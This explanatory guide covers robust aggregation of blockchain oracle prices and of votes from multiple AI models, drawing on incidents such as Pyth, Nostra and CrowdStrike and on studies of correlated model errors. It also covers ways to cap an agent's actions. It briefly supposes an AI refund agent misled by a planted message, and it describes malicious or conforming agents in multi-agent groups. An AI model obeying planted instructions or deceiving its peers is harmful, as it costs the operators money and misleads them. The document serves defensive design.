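*From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) shows that the best way to combine reported prices depends on the attacker's costs. Some costs grow with the size of the distortion, and others are fixed for each price the attacker manipulates. The mean is hardest to manipulate if the fixed cost is negligible and the other cost rises ever more steeply. If only the fixed cost matters, the median is hardest to manipulate. When both matter, the best rule is a trimmed mean, which should drop more of the highest and lowest reports as the fixed cost grows.

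A small example reproduces all three results. Five sources quote the same price, and an attacker wants to raise the combined price by 10%. The table shows the cheapest way to do this, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Cost of raising one price by x% | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1,000, whatever the size | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| x² + 1,000 | 3,250 | 3,675 | 3,300 |

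In the first row, large distortions are so expensive that the attacker moves the mean by raising all five prices by 10%, at a cost of 100 each. Raising three of them is enough to move the median. Under any sensible rule, the attack costs at most 500, because the combined price must rise by 10% if every source does. In the second row, the attacker moves the mean by raising one price by 50%, but still has to raise three to move the median.

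Hernando-Veciana uses this to explain why traditional financial benchmarks are usually means and blockchain oracles usually medians. Flash loans can make a large distortion on a blockchain exchange almost as cheap as a small one, but each manipulated price takes at least one transaction, and often a payment to place that transaction correctly in a block. The theory assumes that honest prices spread symmetrically around the true price, and the result for trimmed means assumes that they are all equal before any manipulation. The theory also covers only deliberate manipulation, so a designer worried about errors such as misplaced decimal points has a further reason to avoid the mean.

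Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, work out the cost for a common type of automated exchange. Each trading pool holds a stock of tokens and a stock of dollars, its price is dollars divided by tokens, and every trade keeps the product of the two stocks constant. An attacker who multiplies the price by r loses

dollars in the pool × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

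when the trade is valued at the true price. Doubling the price in a pool with $4 million on the dollar side therefore loses about $485,000.

To double the median price of five such pools, an attacker has to move the price in three of them and loses about $1.5 million. Doubling the mean costs about $2.4 million, because the cheapest way is to double all five prices. But the mean is cheaper to raise a hundredfold, at about $81 million compared with $97 million for the median. Once a pool's price has tripled, each further dollar of increase costs less than the one before, so the cheapest way to raise the mean that far is to leave four pools almost alone and push the fifth to about 500 times its true price.

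The paper recommends weighting each pool by its depth, meaning the money in it, so that an attacker can't gain much influence by moving a shallow pool. This weighting is the best choice for a median at any size of distortion, but for a mean only when the distortion is small. The choice between median and mean matters less if other traders quickly bring all the pools to one price, because the two then coincide and the attacker has to pay to move the price against the combined depth of every pool.

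### Weights that favoured the wrong reports

Weighting sources can also remove a median's protection against bad values. On 20 September 2021 the oracle network Pyth briefly reported bitcoin at $5,402, far below its market price. Pyth Network's *Root Cause Analysis Report* (2021) traces this to two of the 11 firms supplying the price, whose software mishandled decimals in two different ways and sent values close to zero. An unweighted median of the 11 reports would have stayed within the range of the other nine.

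Pyth gave more weight to firms that stated a narrow margin of error, and it measured that margin in dollars. A report of $1 give or take $1 therefore counted as much as one of $100 give or take $1. The near-zero prices came with very small margins. Pyth also reduced the weight of outliers, but it identified them by their distance from the nearest other report. The two false prices were close together, so neither looked like an outlier. Pyth responded by measuring differences relative to the price.

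### Two quotes at Nostra

Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain, accepted its own token, NSTR, as collateral. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000. In September 2026 one account borrowed about $3.5 million against a small amount of NSTR.

According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), the attacker created a new trading pool for NSTR and put about 1.5 SolvBTC, a bitcoin-backed token, on one side of it, at prices away from NSTR's market price. GeckoTerminal, a service that tracks pool prices, appears to have chosen this pool as a reference because of its reported liquidity. A small purchase then raised the pool's quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. Nostra's oracle, Pragma, already had an unmanipulated price from another service. The false price arrived 10 minutes and 40 seconds later, and Pragma blended the two. An independent researcher known as Sprunky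 calculated that the result was about 8,306 times too high.

These numbers fit a plain average. If the midpoint between a clean price and $99 is 8,306 times the clean price, the clean price was about 0.6 cents. Taking a median wouldn't have helped, because there were only two reports, and the median of two values is usually defined as their mean. Sprunky also puts the true value of the collateral at about $421. Multiplying that by 8,306 gives almost exactly the $3.5 million borrowed, which leaves no room for the safety margin lenders normally require, so the $421 may be a minimum calculated from the loan.

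When two quotes are that far apart, at least one is wrong, but the gap alone doesn't reveal which, since a token can crash or soar. Averaging them gives a price that neither source reported. Nostra could have refused to lend until the quotes agreed, or valued collateral at the lower quote and debts at the higher one, which would have put NSTR at 0.6 cents. The second rule makes theft by overvaluation harder, but a single false low quote could then trigger the liquidation of sound loans, so the rule is safer for granting new loans than for closing old ones.

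Depth weighting would have helped only if someone measured depth properly, because the attacker's pool looked liquid but held money far from the trading price, where it did nothing to stop a small purchase from moving the price. Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. Nostra had also paused borrowing against two other tokens in March 2025, after its oracle overstated their value about threefold. It admitted then that it had no fallback source.

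### Compound's second source

Compound, a lending protocol on Ethereum, used its second source to check the first instead of blending the two. In November 2020, it took the price of DAI, the dollar token described earlier, from the exchange Coinbase. It accepted that price only if it was within 20% of an anchor, a time-weighted average price from the blockchain exchange Uniswap. Otherwise, Compound kept the last accepted price.

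On 26 November, DAI rose to about $1.30 on Coinbase. It isn't clear whether anyone manipulated the price. At that price, DAI borrowers' debts were worth 30% more, enough to lower a health factor from 1.2 to 0.92. Liquidators closed about $89 million of loans.

The check would have rejected $1.30 if the anchor had been $1.00, but DAI was also trading above a dollar on Uniswap, which raised the anchor enough for the Coinbase price to pass. The second source did limit how far the price could go, but the limit was too loose for a token meant to stay at a dollar. With a 5% band, the Uniswap average would have had to reach about $1.24 before Compound accepted $1.30. A band that narrow would be too tight for ether, so the two assets need different bands.

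If Compound had taken the median price from five exchanges, a disturbance on Coinbase would have affected only one of the five reports. With two sources, it could only accept Coinbase's price or leave its own price unchanged.

### Several sources and still a wrong price at Vesu

On 4 September 2026, two weeks before the Nostra theft, the Pragma oracle had already briefly given wrong prices to Vesu, another lending protocol on Starknet. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports 47 liquidated positions and about $3 million of affected collateral. Vesu said its own contracts had worked as intended.

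Vesu's design did allow for several price sources. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, describes Vesu's prices as medians of multiple sources, with additional checks on the number of sources and the age of the data. An audit by ChainSecurity lists settings for both checks, which Vesu stores separately for each asset.

According to Whale Alert's summary, Vesu publicly blamed Pragma but did not say how the prices went wrong. The validity proof narrows the possible causes, because a median can fall outside the range of honest reports only if at least half the reports are false. Few sources may have been live for those assets, so one or two false reports were enough. Several suppliers may have made the same mistake. Or the reports may have been correct and the fault arose where Pragma combines or delivers them, in which case the number of sources made no difference.

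Vesu's additional checks can't reliably detect any of these. Requiring enough sources helps with the first, but neither the number of sources nor a price's age shows whether the price is right.

Pragma's many suppliers all feed one contract, so a fault after the combining step is a danger. Asymmetric Research's *All Roads Lead to Panic* (2026) describes a function in that contract that lacked a permission check. For about ten cents, anyone could have added the ether price to a list meant for a different kind of asset, and every request for that price would then have failed. The list had no way to remove an entry, so the repair would have required a new version of the contract. Pragma fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Adding more suppliers would not have protected anyone from this flaw, though it doesn't explain what happened to Vesu, because it would have produced missing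 prices, not false ones.

### When to refuse an answer

A minimum-source rule makes the consumer reject a combined value unless enough sources have reported recently. The validity proof gives the smallest safe number, but setting the minimum too high stops the consumer needlessly. At least one of the 31 reports was missing in 13.46% of the Chainlink rounds that Zhai and colleagues studied, so requiring all 31 would have blocked about one round in seven. A small token like NSTR may not have three separate markets, in which case it is sensible not to accept it as collateral.

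The consumer can also refuse a value when the sources disagree. A good test requires enough reports to lie close to the combined value, for example 21 of 31 within 2% of the median. Comparing the highest report with the lowest is a poor test because any single source could stop the feed, as either of the two nodes that put ether at $27 billion would have. The 2% test would also have stopped the Nostra loan immediately, because the blended price was about $50 and neither quote was close to it.

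In a fast market, this test can fail although every source is honest. In the most scattered complete round of the Chainlink data, even the tightest group of 21 reports spanned 8.51% of the price, so the 2% rule would have rejected it. A designer has to account for such periods when choosing the limit.

Some oracles publish a measure of how much their sources disagree alongside the price, and let the consumer decide whether to use the price. When Pyth reported bitcoin at $5,402, the margin was $21,623, four times the price (Fortune, 2021). Any contract that required the margin to be below a few percent of the price would have rejected it. Some programs did not check the margin and liquidated their users' positions.

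All these rules count sources, and the count is misleading if several sources get their information from the same place. In the validity proof, an honest node is one that passes on what it reads unchanged. If all 31 nodes read the same wrong figure from one data firm, the honest range is that single wrong number, and the median equals it. GeckoTerminal only relayed the price in the attacker's pool. If Nostra had added a third source that relayed the same pool's price, two of the three quotes would have been about $99. The median would then have been about $99 too, twice the false price that the blend gave NSTR.

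An agent should therefore count the places where its information originates, which for a price are the markets where people trade. If it finds the same claim on three news sites, it should trace each one to its origin, and treat them as one source if all three copied the same press release. This is harder when the sources are AI models, which can make the same mistake without citing anything in common.

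## Why several AI models are not several independent sources

A coding agent can ask three language models whether a patch is safe and follow the majority. Blockchain oracles similarly take the median of several sources, which protects against dishonest sources as long as enough of the others are honest. But an honest model can still be wrong, so a vote helps only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different questions.

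### Three votes with a shared cause

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as a false claim that all three picked up in training. On 5% of questions this cause makes all three wrong. On the other 95%, each errs independently at a rate of 5.26%, which keeps its total at 10%. The majority is now wrong about twice as often as before:

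0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 0.058

Adding models barely helps when they share a cause of error. Nine independent models would give a wrong majority 0.09% of the time, but with the shared cause they still do so 5.0% of the time. Requiring a unanimous answer doesn't help either. When three independent models agree, they are wrong about 0.14% of the time, compared with 5.8% with the shared cause.

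The calculation assumes that the models are equally accurate, that the shared cause always misleads all of them, and that wrong answers coincide. The last assumption always holds for a yes-or-no question. When there are many possible wrong answers, the shared cause matters even more, because independent errors usually scatter and rarely form a majority, while a shared misconception tends to produce the same wrong answer each time.

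Researchers usually summarise this dependence as a correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the models always err together. In the example, the correlation is 0.47.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are tempting and would attract people too, but these shared errors can still mislead an agent that counts the models' votes.

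Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The leading models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies. The table shows results on the same 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
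| The three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote. The real three gained little over a single judge.

A common formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their correlation of 0.39 makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote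 among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

Pairwise correlations can also hide the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems, which Chen graded by running the code. Voting among the models could not have produced a correct answer to any of these problems. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always found the answer, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed the same 10 of 79. Models can guess some answers correctly when given four options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often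 every model will fail an agent's open-ended questions.

### Do stronger models err more alike?

Most of this evidence suggests that more capable models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared developers. In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors were nearly three times as correlated among the leading judges as among the small ones.

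Stronger models still fail together less often, because they fail less often overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

By the table's figures, two leading judges are both wrong on about 5% of pairs, and two small ones on about 16%. Replacing strong models with weak ones to get more varied errors is therefore usually a mistake, but adding weak models to strong ones can help. When the five small models joined the six leading ones, the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on the table's data, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a second set about safety. On the first set, however, using only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 gave 93.3%.

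Mistakes in the answer key may inflate the correlation among strong models. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same error. These false errors are a larger share of a strong model's errors because it makes few real ones. The key can also be a matter of opinion. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three recent models diagnosed students' mistakes in tutoring transcripts. They agreed with each other more than with the human experts (0.76–0.78 against 0.52–0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A consumer that needs the experts' reading gains little from adding a second model in this task, whether the models or the experts are right.

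### Causes a designer can remove

The easiest cause to remove is one model reading another's answer. The software can prevent this by collecting every vote before it shows any model the others' answers.

If three models read the same retrieved page, an attacker needs to plant only one false page to mislead all three. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes a case without an attacker, in which four systems searched company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. Other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. They found a limit in 138 of the 140 sampled filings where all four systems had reported one, and in 16 of the 220 where all four had reported none. The systems hadn't simply overlooked a clause in the extracts they received in any of those 16 filings, so the problem was probably the extracts themselves or how the task defined a limit.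 A fifth model with the same extracts and instructions would probably have missed those limits too. Letting each model search separately helps, provided the searches don't lead back to the same page.

A shared base model is harder to avoid, because companies build many products on a few base models and don't always say which. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. Choosing different brands also reduces shared errors only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues, who read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activations, found that pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, this lowers the rate of shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting each model's error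 rate to 7% would lower it further, to 2.8%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different developers, had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

Designers have little control over how much models' training data overlaps, but they can choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their responses compress together. Groups of five chosen for variety on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain is small, but the method doesn't need an answer key.

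Asking one model the same question repeatedly removes none of these causes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests that put each hard science question to a model 50 times. For GPT-4.1, an older model, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the replies agreed. Repetition can show where a model's answers vary, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

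### Voting or debate

In a debate, models read each other's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Their answers are then no longer independent, but one model with the right answer can persuade the rest even when most start out wrong, a situation in which a vote would fail. In the mathematical model from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), whether discussion beats voting depends on how accurate the agents are alone and how often they withhold disagreement.

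Models sometimes give in to a majority, especially small models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when all seven of an agent's peers gave a wrong answer, large models went along 7% of the time and small ones 28%. A single dissenting peer slightly reduced this for large models but not for small ones, which mostly kept their answer only when the dissenters were close to a majority. An agent that gives in may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that such agents' internal activations still represented the premise behind their original answer. A unanimous result after a debate can therefore overstate how far the models agree.

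*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents answering a question about whether spiders approach people. At the start, four agents were right and three were wrong, all with confidence between 55% and 63%, so an immediate vote would have been correct. After three rounds, they had settled on the wrong answer, one of them with 80% confidence. The effect varies between benchmarks. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), the average accuracy of a small Qwen model fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds, but rose by about one percentage point on common-sense questions.

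It makes sense to record independent votes first and open a discussion only if they conflict. The software can then accept a changed vote only when an agent points to something checkable, such as a failing test.

### The case for voting

Voting is most useful against random slips, such as misreading one figure on an invoice. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this use of voting, which splits a job into small steps and has several cheap models run each step a total of five times. It then groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is too close, it adds runs, up to 13.

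If each run is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, five votes reduce the error rate to 0.12% and 13 votes reduce it to about one in a million. On invoices, customer-support tickets and contracts, the paper reports an error rate of 0.11% with five votes and 3.4 errors per million steps with up to 13. It also reports 80% lower costs, though each step took about 47% longer because the system waited for the slowest run.

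These results depend on errors being independent, and on models that do err rarely giving the same wrong answer. Patel and colleagues put the error correlation between model families at 0.08, far below the other measurements above, and give a formula for its effect:

error ≤ (1 − correlation) × error if independent + correlation × error of one model

At a correlation of 0.08, the limit is 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported rate. The true rate could be lower, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The paper claims that the design tolerates correlations up to about 0.99, but its formula, solved correctly for 13 votes, guarantees the target only up to about 0.00005. Confirming the reported rate by experiment would take a very large test, because the rate is about one error in 294,000 steps.

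The design can still be useful, because small steps with definite answers probably produce more random errors than hard questions do, and voting removes many of them. The paper acknowledges that the design can't correct a bias that all the models share.

### Agreement when some agents are faulty

A program that counts votes differs from a group of agents that must reach agreement by exchanging messages. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying. Classical protocols, in which the participants follow fixed rules, can reach agreement if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

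Language models don't reliably follow such rules. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a preference for which number won. In 600 runs without malicious agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement, and most of the others ran out of time. Merely warning the larger of the two models that malicious agents might be present cut its success rate from 75% to 59%. Adding malicious agents reduced success further, mainly by preventing agreement and rarely by steering the group to an invalid number. Both models were small, so leading models may do better.

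*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting that groups of seven agents still functioned on school mathematics problems with up to six malicious members. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and ignore bad advice, but it has no independent way to check a number that is right only because others choose it.

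Designers can avoid much of the problem by having an ordinary program collect the answers, enforce the deadline and count the votes. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) has some agents write answers and others score them, then combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of faulty scorers. This protects against a dishonest minority, but not against scorers that make the same mistake. Weighting votes by each agent's stated confidence is risky because a malicious agent can misreport it, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out. Pyth's false bitcoin price shows that overstated confidence can do the same damage without malice.

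### Second sources that are not models

A second source is more useful if its errors have causes unrelated to how language models learn. In the shared-cause example, a check that catches 80% of wrong answers, whatever their cause, would reduce the error rate from 5.8% to about 1.2%. Adding six more models would reduce it only to 5.0%.

Developers can check code by running it and comparing the results with the expected ones, which would have exposed Moonwell's pricing error. The expected results should come from past records or a person's specification, because a model that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same mistake.

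A database query can settle whether an invoice matches an order or a customer has already had a refund. The agent should query the original records, because another model's summary could reintroduce the shared errors. For mathematics and some software, a formal proof checker such as Lean verifies each step by fixed rules. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user needed, so someone still has to read the statement. Physical measurements can confirm claims about the world. For example, a scale can weigh a shipment that a model has reported complete. Instruments also fail, as the sensor on Qantas flight 72 did, but not because of the errors that models share.

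Many outputs, such as legal arguments, cannot be checked this way as a whole, but an agent can still check parts of them. For example, it can check whether each cited case exists in a court's database and contains the quoted words.

Ordinary code can also expose some shared errors without access to the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that number A is below number B and that A is above B. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data.

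### Answers with a range or an abstention

A source can also report how unsure it is, which gives the consumer grounds to refuse. Park, Bastani and Kim (2022), in *ACon²*, developed a method of this kind for price oracles. For each source, it maintains a range that should contain the next price. The range widens after a miss and can narrow while the source remains predictable. The method then keeps every price that lies in enough of the ranges:

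consensus set = prices inside at least K − β of the K ranges

Here β is the largest number of sources that an attacker may control. Suppose there are three sources and β = 1. If two ranges are $1,980–2,010 and $1,990–2,020, and an attacker has moved the third to $3,900–4,100, the consensus set is $1,990–2,010. An attacker who moves two ranges exceeds the limit of one. If they move them to different places, no price lies in two of the three ranges, so the set is empty, which is a signal to stop. If they move both to the same place, the set contains only false prices and there is no alarm.

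Over a long run, the set is guaranteed to miss the true price at a rate no higher than the sum of the sources' target miss rates, plus an error term. That term shrinks with time if each source's range-setting method works as intended. With three sources that each target 1%, the set therefore misses at most about 3% of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit the set's width, so a range from zero to a billion dollars would satisfy it. Park and colleagues suggest that a lender value collateral at the low end of the set and treat a wide range as a warning.

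The proof makes three assumptions. First, an unmanipulated source's price must follow the same distribution as the true price, which is roughly correct when traders quickly close price gaps between markets. Second, the sources' prices must be independent of each other and of the true price, given the data observed so far. Third, the designer must know β or an upper limit for it, and the paper suggests half the number of sources, rounded down, as that limit.

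An agent could apply the same rule to verdicts. Each model would list every verdict it can't rule out, and the agent would act only if exactly one verdict appeared on enough lists. The first assumption is the hardest to meet here, because no trader profits from correcting a misconception that several models share. ACon² also adjusts each range using the source's own later prices, not the true price. Adjusting a model's lists using its own later answers would measure only its consistency, so a designer would need to compare the lists regularly with answers that people or non-AI checks have confirmed.

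## Limiting what the agent can do with a bad input

Every guard described so far can let a wrong value through. A designer can therefore limit the agent's actions as well as its inputs, so that an error nobody catches in time causes a known and tolerable loss.

### Caps on each action and each period

Suppose an AI agent issues refunds for a shop, and a planted message convinces it that every request is valid. The worst loss is:

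cap per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

If refunds are capped at $200 each and the agent can make six a minute for 45 minutes before it is stopped, it can make 270 refunds and lose up to $54,000. Slowing it to one refund a minute cuts that to $9,000, and most shops would barely notice the difference. Lowering the cap to $50 also helps, but then staff have to approve more refunds.

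Response time must be counted until the stop takes effect, not just until the first alarm. Moonwell's risk manager spotted the false price within four minutes, but correcting it took five days.

A cap on total refunds per period limits losses even if no one notices the bad input. But if a $5,000 daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can pay out 25 refunds of $200 just before midnight and 25 more just after, for a total of $10,000 in under ten minutes. Applying the cap to the past 24 hours instead prevents this.

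An attacker who can open a hundred accounts can get around a limit per account, so caps also have to apply to a total, such as all payouts from a vault. At the exchange Ostium, a thief took $23.75 million in about five minutes. Capping payouts from the whole vault at $1 million in any hour would have held the loss to $1 million, provided someone halted trading within the hour. But an honest trader who had won $3 million would have had to wait for part of the money.

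### Staged release

When an agent or a company sends the same change to many machines, it can limit the damage by sending it to a few first. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack using patterns that CrowdStrike sends over the internet. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without trying it on a few machines first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

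CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for one type of pattern, which listed 21 input fields, and the code on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never read it. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value there. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

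CrowdStrike checked new patterns with a program before release, but the program relied on the same definition and also expected 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) cites other reasons for confidence: a stress test in March and four earlier patterns of the same type that had worked in production. None of them had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that a pattern using it would work.

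CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the patterns, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data. If it had sent the new pattern to 1% of the same machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since added stages for patterns, with a waiting period after each.

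Staging works only if the fault appears during the wait. A fault that appears only at the end of the month would pass every stage. The fault here would have appeared in time, because the crash came as soon as Windows reported the relevant kind of event. The monitoring must also treat a lack of reports from a machine as a bad sign, because a crashed machine sends no error report.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had the same gap between code and configuration. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages within three weeks, both after the company sent a configuration change to its whole network within seconds. The second change was meant to protect against a newly found software flaw, but it cut off 28% of the applications that Cloudflare serves for about 25 minutes. That change was urgent, but the company concluded that instant changes are "rarely necessary".

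For an AI agent, the equivalent of configuration includes its instructions, its list of tools and the documents it consults. A new paragraph in the instructions can change its behaviour as much as new code, so it should go through the same stages. The agent can also carry out bulk actions in stages. An agent that corrects 50,000 customer records could change 50, wait for a check, then change 1,000, then the rest.

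### Undoing the input and undoing the harm

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty pattern after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but Microsoft was still publishing instructions for manual repairs the next day. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

An agent's owner should test whether the effects of an action can be reversed, not just whether the faulty input can be withdrawn. Before a bulk edit, the software can save a copy of the records, and someone should check that the copy can be restored. Hu and Ruan judge blockchain defences partly by whether detection and response come before the loss becomes irreversible. Caps can likewise be stricter for actions that are hard to undo. For example, an agent might be allowed to draft a thousand emails an hour but send only twenty.

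### How much error a safety margin absorbs

Lending protocols limit their losses by lending less than the collateral is worth. Deng, Beillahi and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of DeFi Oracles*, a Bank of Canada discussion paper, calculate how much oracle error such margins can absorb. (The work appeared earlier that year as *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (2024).) Their tool, OVer, works in four steps:

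1. It reads a contract's source code and finds the checks that a loan must pass.
2. It turns the checks into formulas. Contracts often loop through a borrower's assets one by one, and OVer replaces each loop with a sum.
3. It writes each formula twice, once with the true prices and once with reported prices that may be wrong by up to a chosen percentage.
4. A solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, searches for the strictest limit that the loan is certain to meet at true prices whenever it passes at reported ones.

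Compound's contract, for example, has a setting called the collateral factor. At 0.7, a user can borrow up to 70 cents for each dollar of collateral. OVer finds that with price errors of up to 10%, the same setting permits loans of up to 86 cents per true dollar. A short formula reproduces this result:

largest true loan per dollar = collateral factor × (1 + error) ÷ (1 − error)

In the worst case, collateral is priced 10% too high and debt 10% too low, so a loan can reach 0.7 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.856 of the collateral's true value. The apparent 30% margin is then only about 14%. To keep true loans at or below 70 cents per dollar of collateral despite these errors, a designer has to set the factor at about 0.57.

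The loan exceeds its collateral once the result passes 1. Deng and colleagues calculated the error at which this happens for nine real protocols and a fictional one, with specific settings for each:

| Protocol | Largest error tolerated |
|---|---|
| TestAMM (fictional) | 42% |
| Warp | 20% |
| Compound | 17% |
| Euler, Morpho | 9% |
| Aave, dForce | 8% |
| xToken | 2% |
| Solo, Beefy | 0% |

TestAMM has the same 0.7 setting as Compound but tolerates far larger price errors, because only one of its two prices can be wrong. xToken and Beefy don't require collateral, so their only margin for error is the fee they charge.

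On ether's most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022, the researchers found a maximum deviation of 13.9% on Chainlink and 42.5% on the exchange Uniswap. Six of the seven protocols they compared with this history had too small a margin, at least for a time.

That finding probably overstates the danger. Nobody knows the true price at each moment, so the study estimates the oracle's error from how far the reported price moved between updates or within about half an hour. If the price falls 13.9% in that time, the error at any one moment may be much smaller. The tolerances are the more useful result, and they don't depend on how the study measures error. Some assets can lose more than 8% in an evening, so an 8% margin is small for them.

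Deng and colleagues also simulated a one-hour delay like MakerDAO's. In one case, it reduced the deviation from 12.6% to 7.8%. Over another period of about eight days, it raised the largest deviation from 3.3% to 15.3%, which five of the protocols could not tolerate. They conclude that added delays are often insufficient or even detrimental. The simulation supports this for true prices that are changing, but it doesn't count false prices that someone might stop during the delay.

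For xToken, where an attacker could deposit, push the price up and withdraw at a profit, the paper proposes a limit that tightens as the trade grows:

allowed price change = allowed profit ÷ size of trade

With an allowed profit of $1,000, a $10,000 trade can go through after a price change of up to 10%, but a $1 million trade can go through only if the change is 0.1% or less. This caps the gain from a false price at $1,000 per trade.

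### Less certain inputs, smaller actions

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the worst day, which makes it wasteful on a calm one. If the oracle reports how uncertain its price is, the contract can adjust the loan instead:

largest loan = collateral factor × amount of collateral × (price − margin of error)

With 10 ETH at $2,000 each and a factor of 0.8, a margin of $10 allows a loan of $15,920, and a margin of $300 allows $13,600. Pyth's false bitcoin price had a margin four times the price, so the formula gives a negative number and the contract would have lent nothing.

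As with Nostra's two quotes, the lower figure suits new loans better than existing ones. Basing liquidations on the high end of the range would protect sound loans, but it would also let bad ones stay open longer in a crash.

An agent can limit the size of its actions in the same way if its source's error rate is known. If the shop accepts an average loss of $10 per refund, it can allow refunds of up to $200 when the verdict is wrong 5% of the time, and $50 when it is wrong 20% of the time. These error rates should come from past cases that someone has checked, not from the model's stated confidence.

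### Cloudflare's check without a fallback

A guard that blocks an input also needs a fallback, a rule for what the consumer does next. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows what can happen without one.

Cloudflare scores each visit to a website for signs of a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The scoring model relies on a file of about 60 traits, called features. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes with a database query and sends it to its whole network. That morning, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, and the file grew past the software's limit of 200 features. The size check returned an error, but the programmers had written no code to handle it, so the software crashed. Visitors to the affected websites saw error pages.

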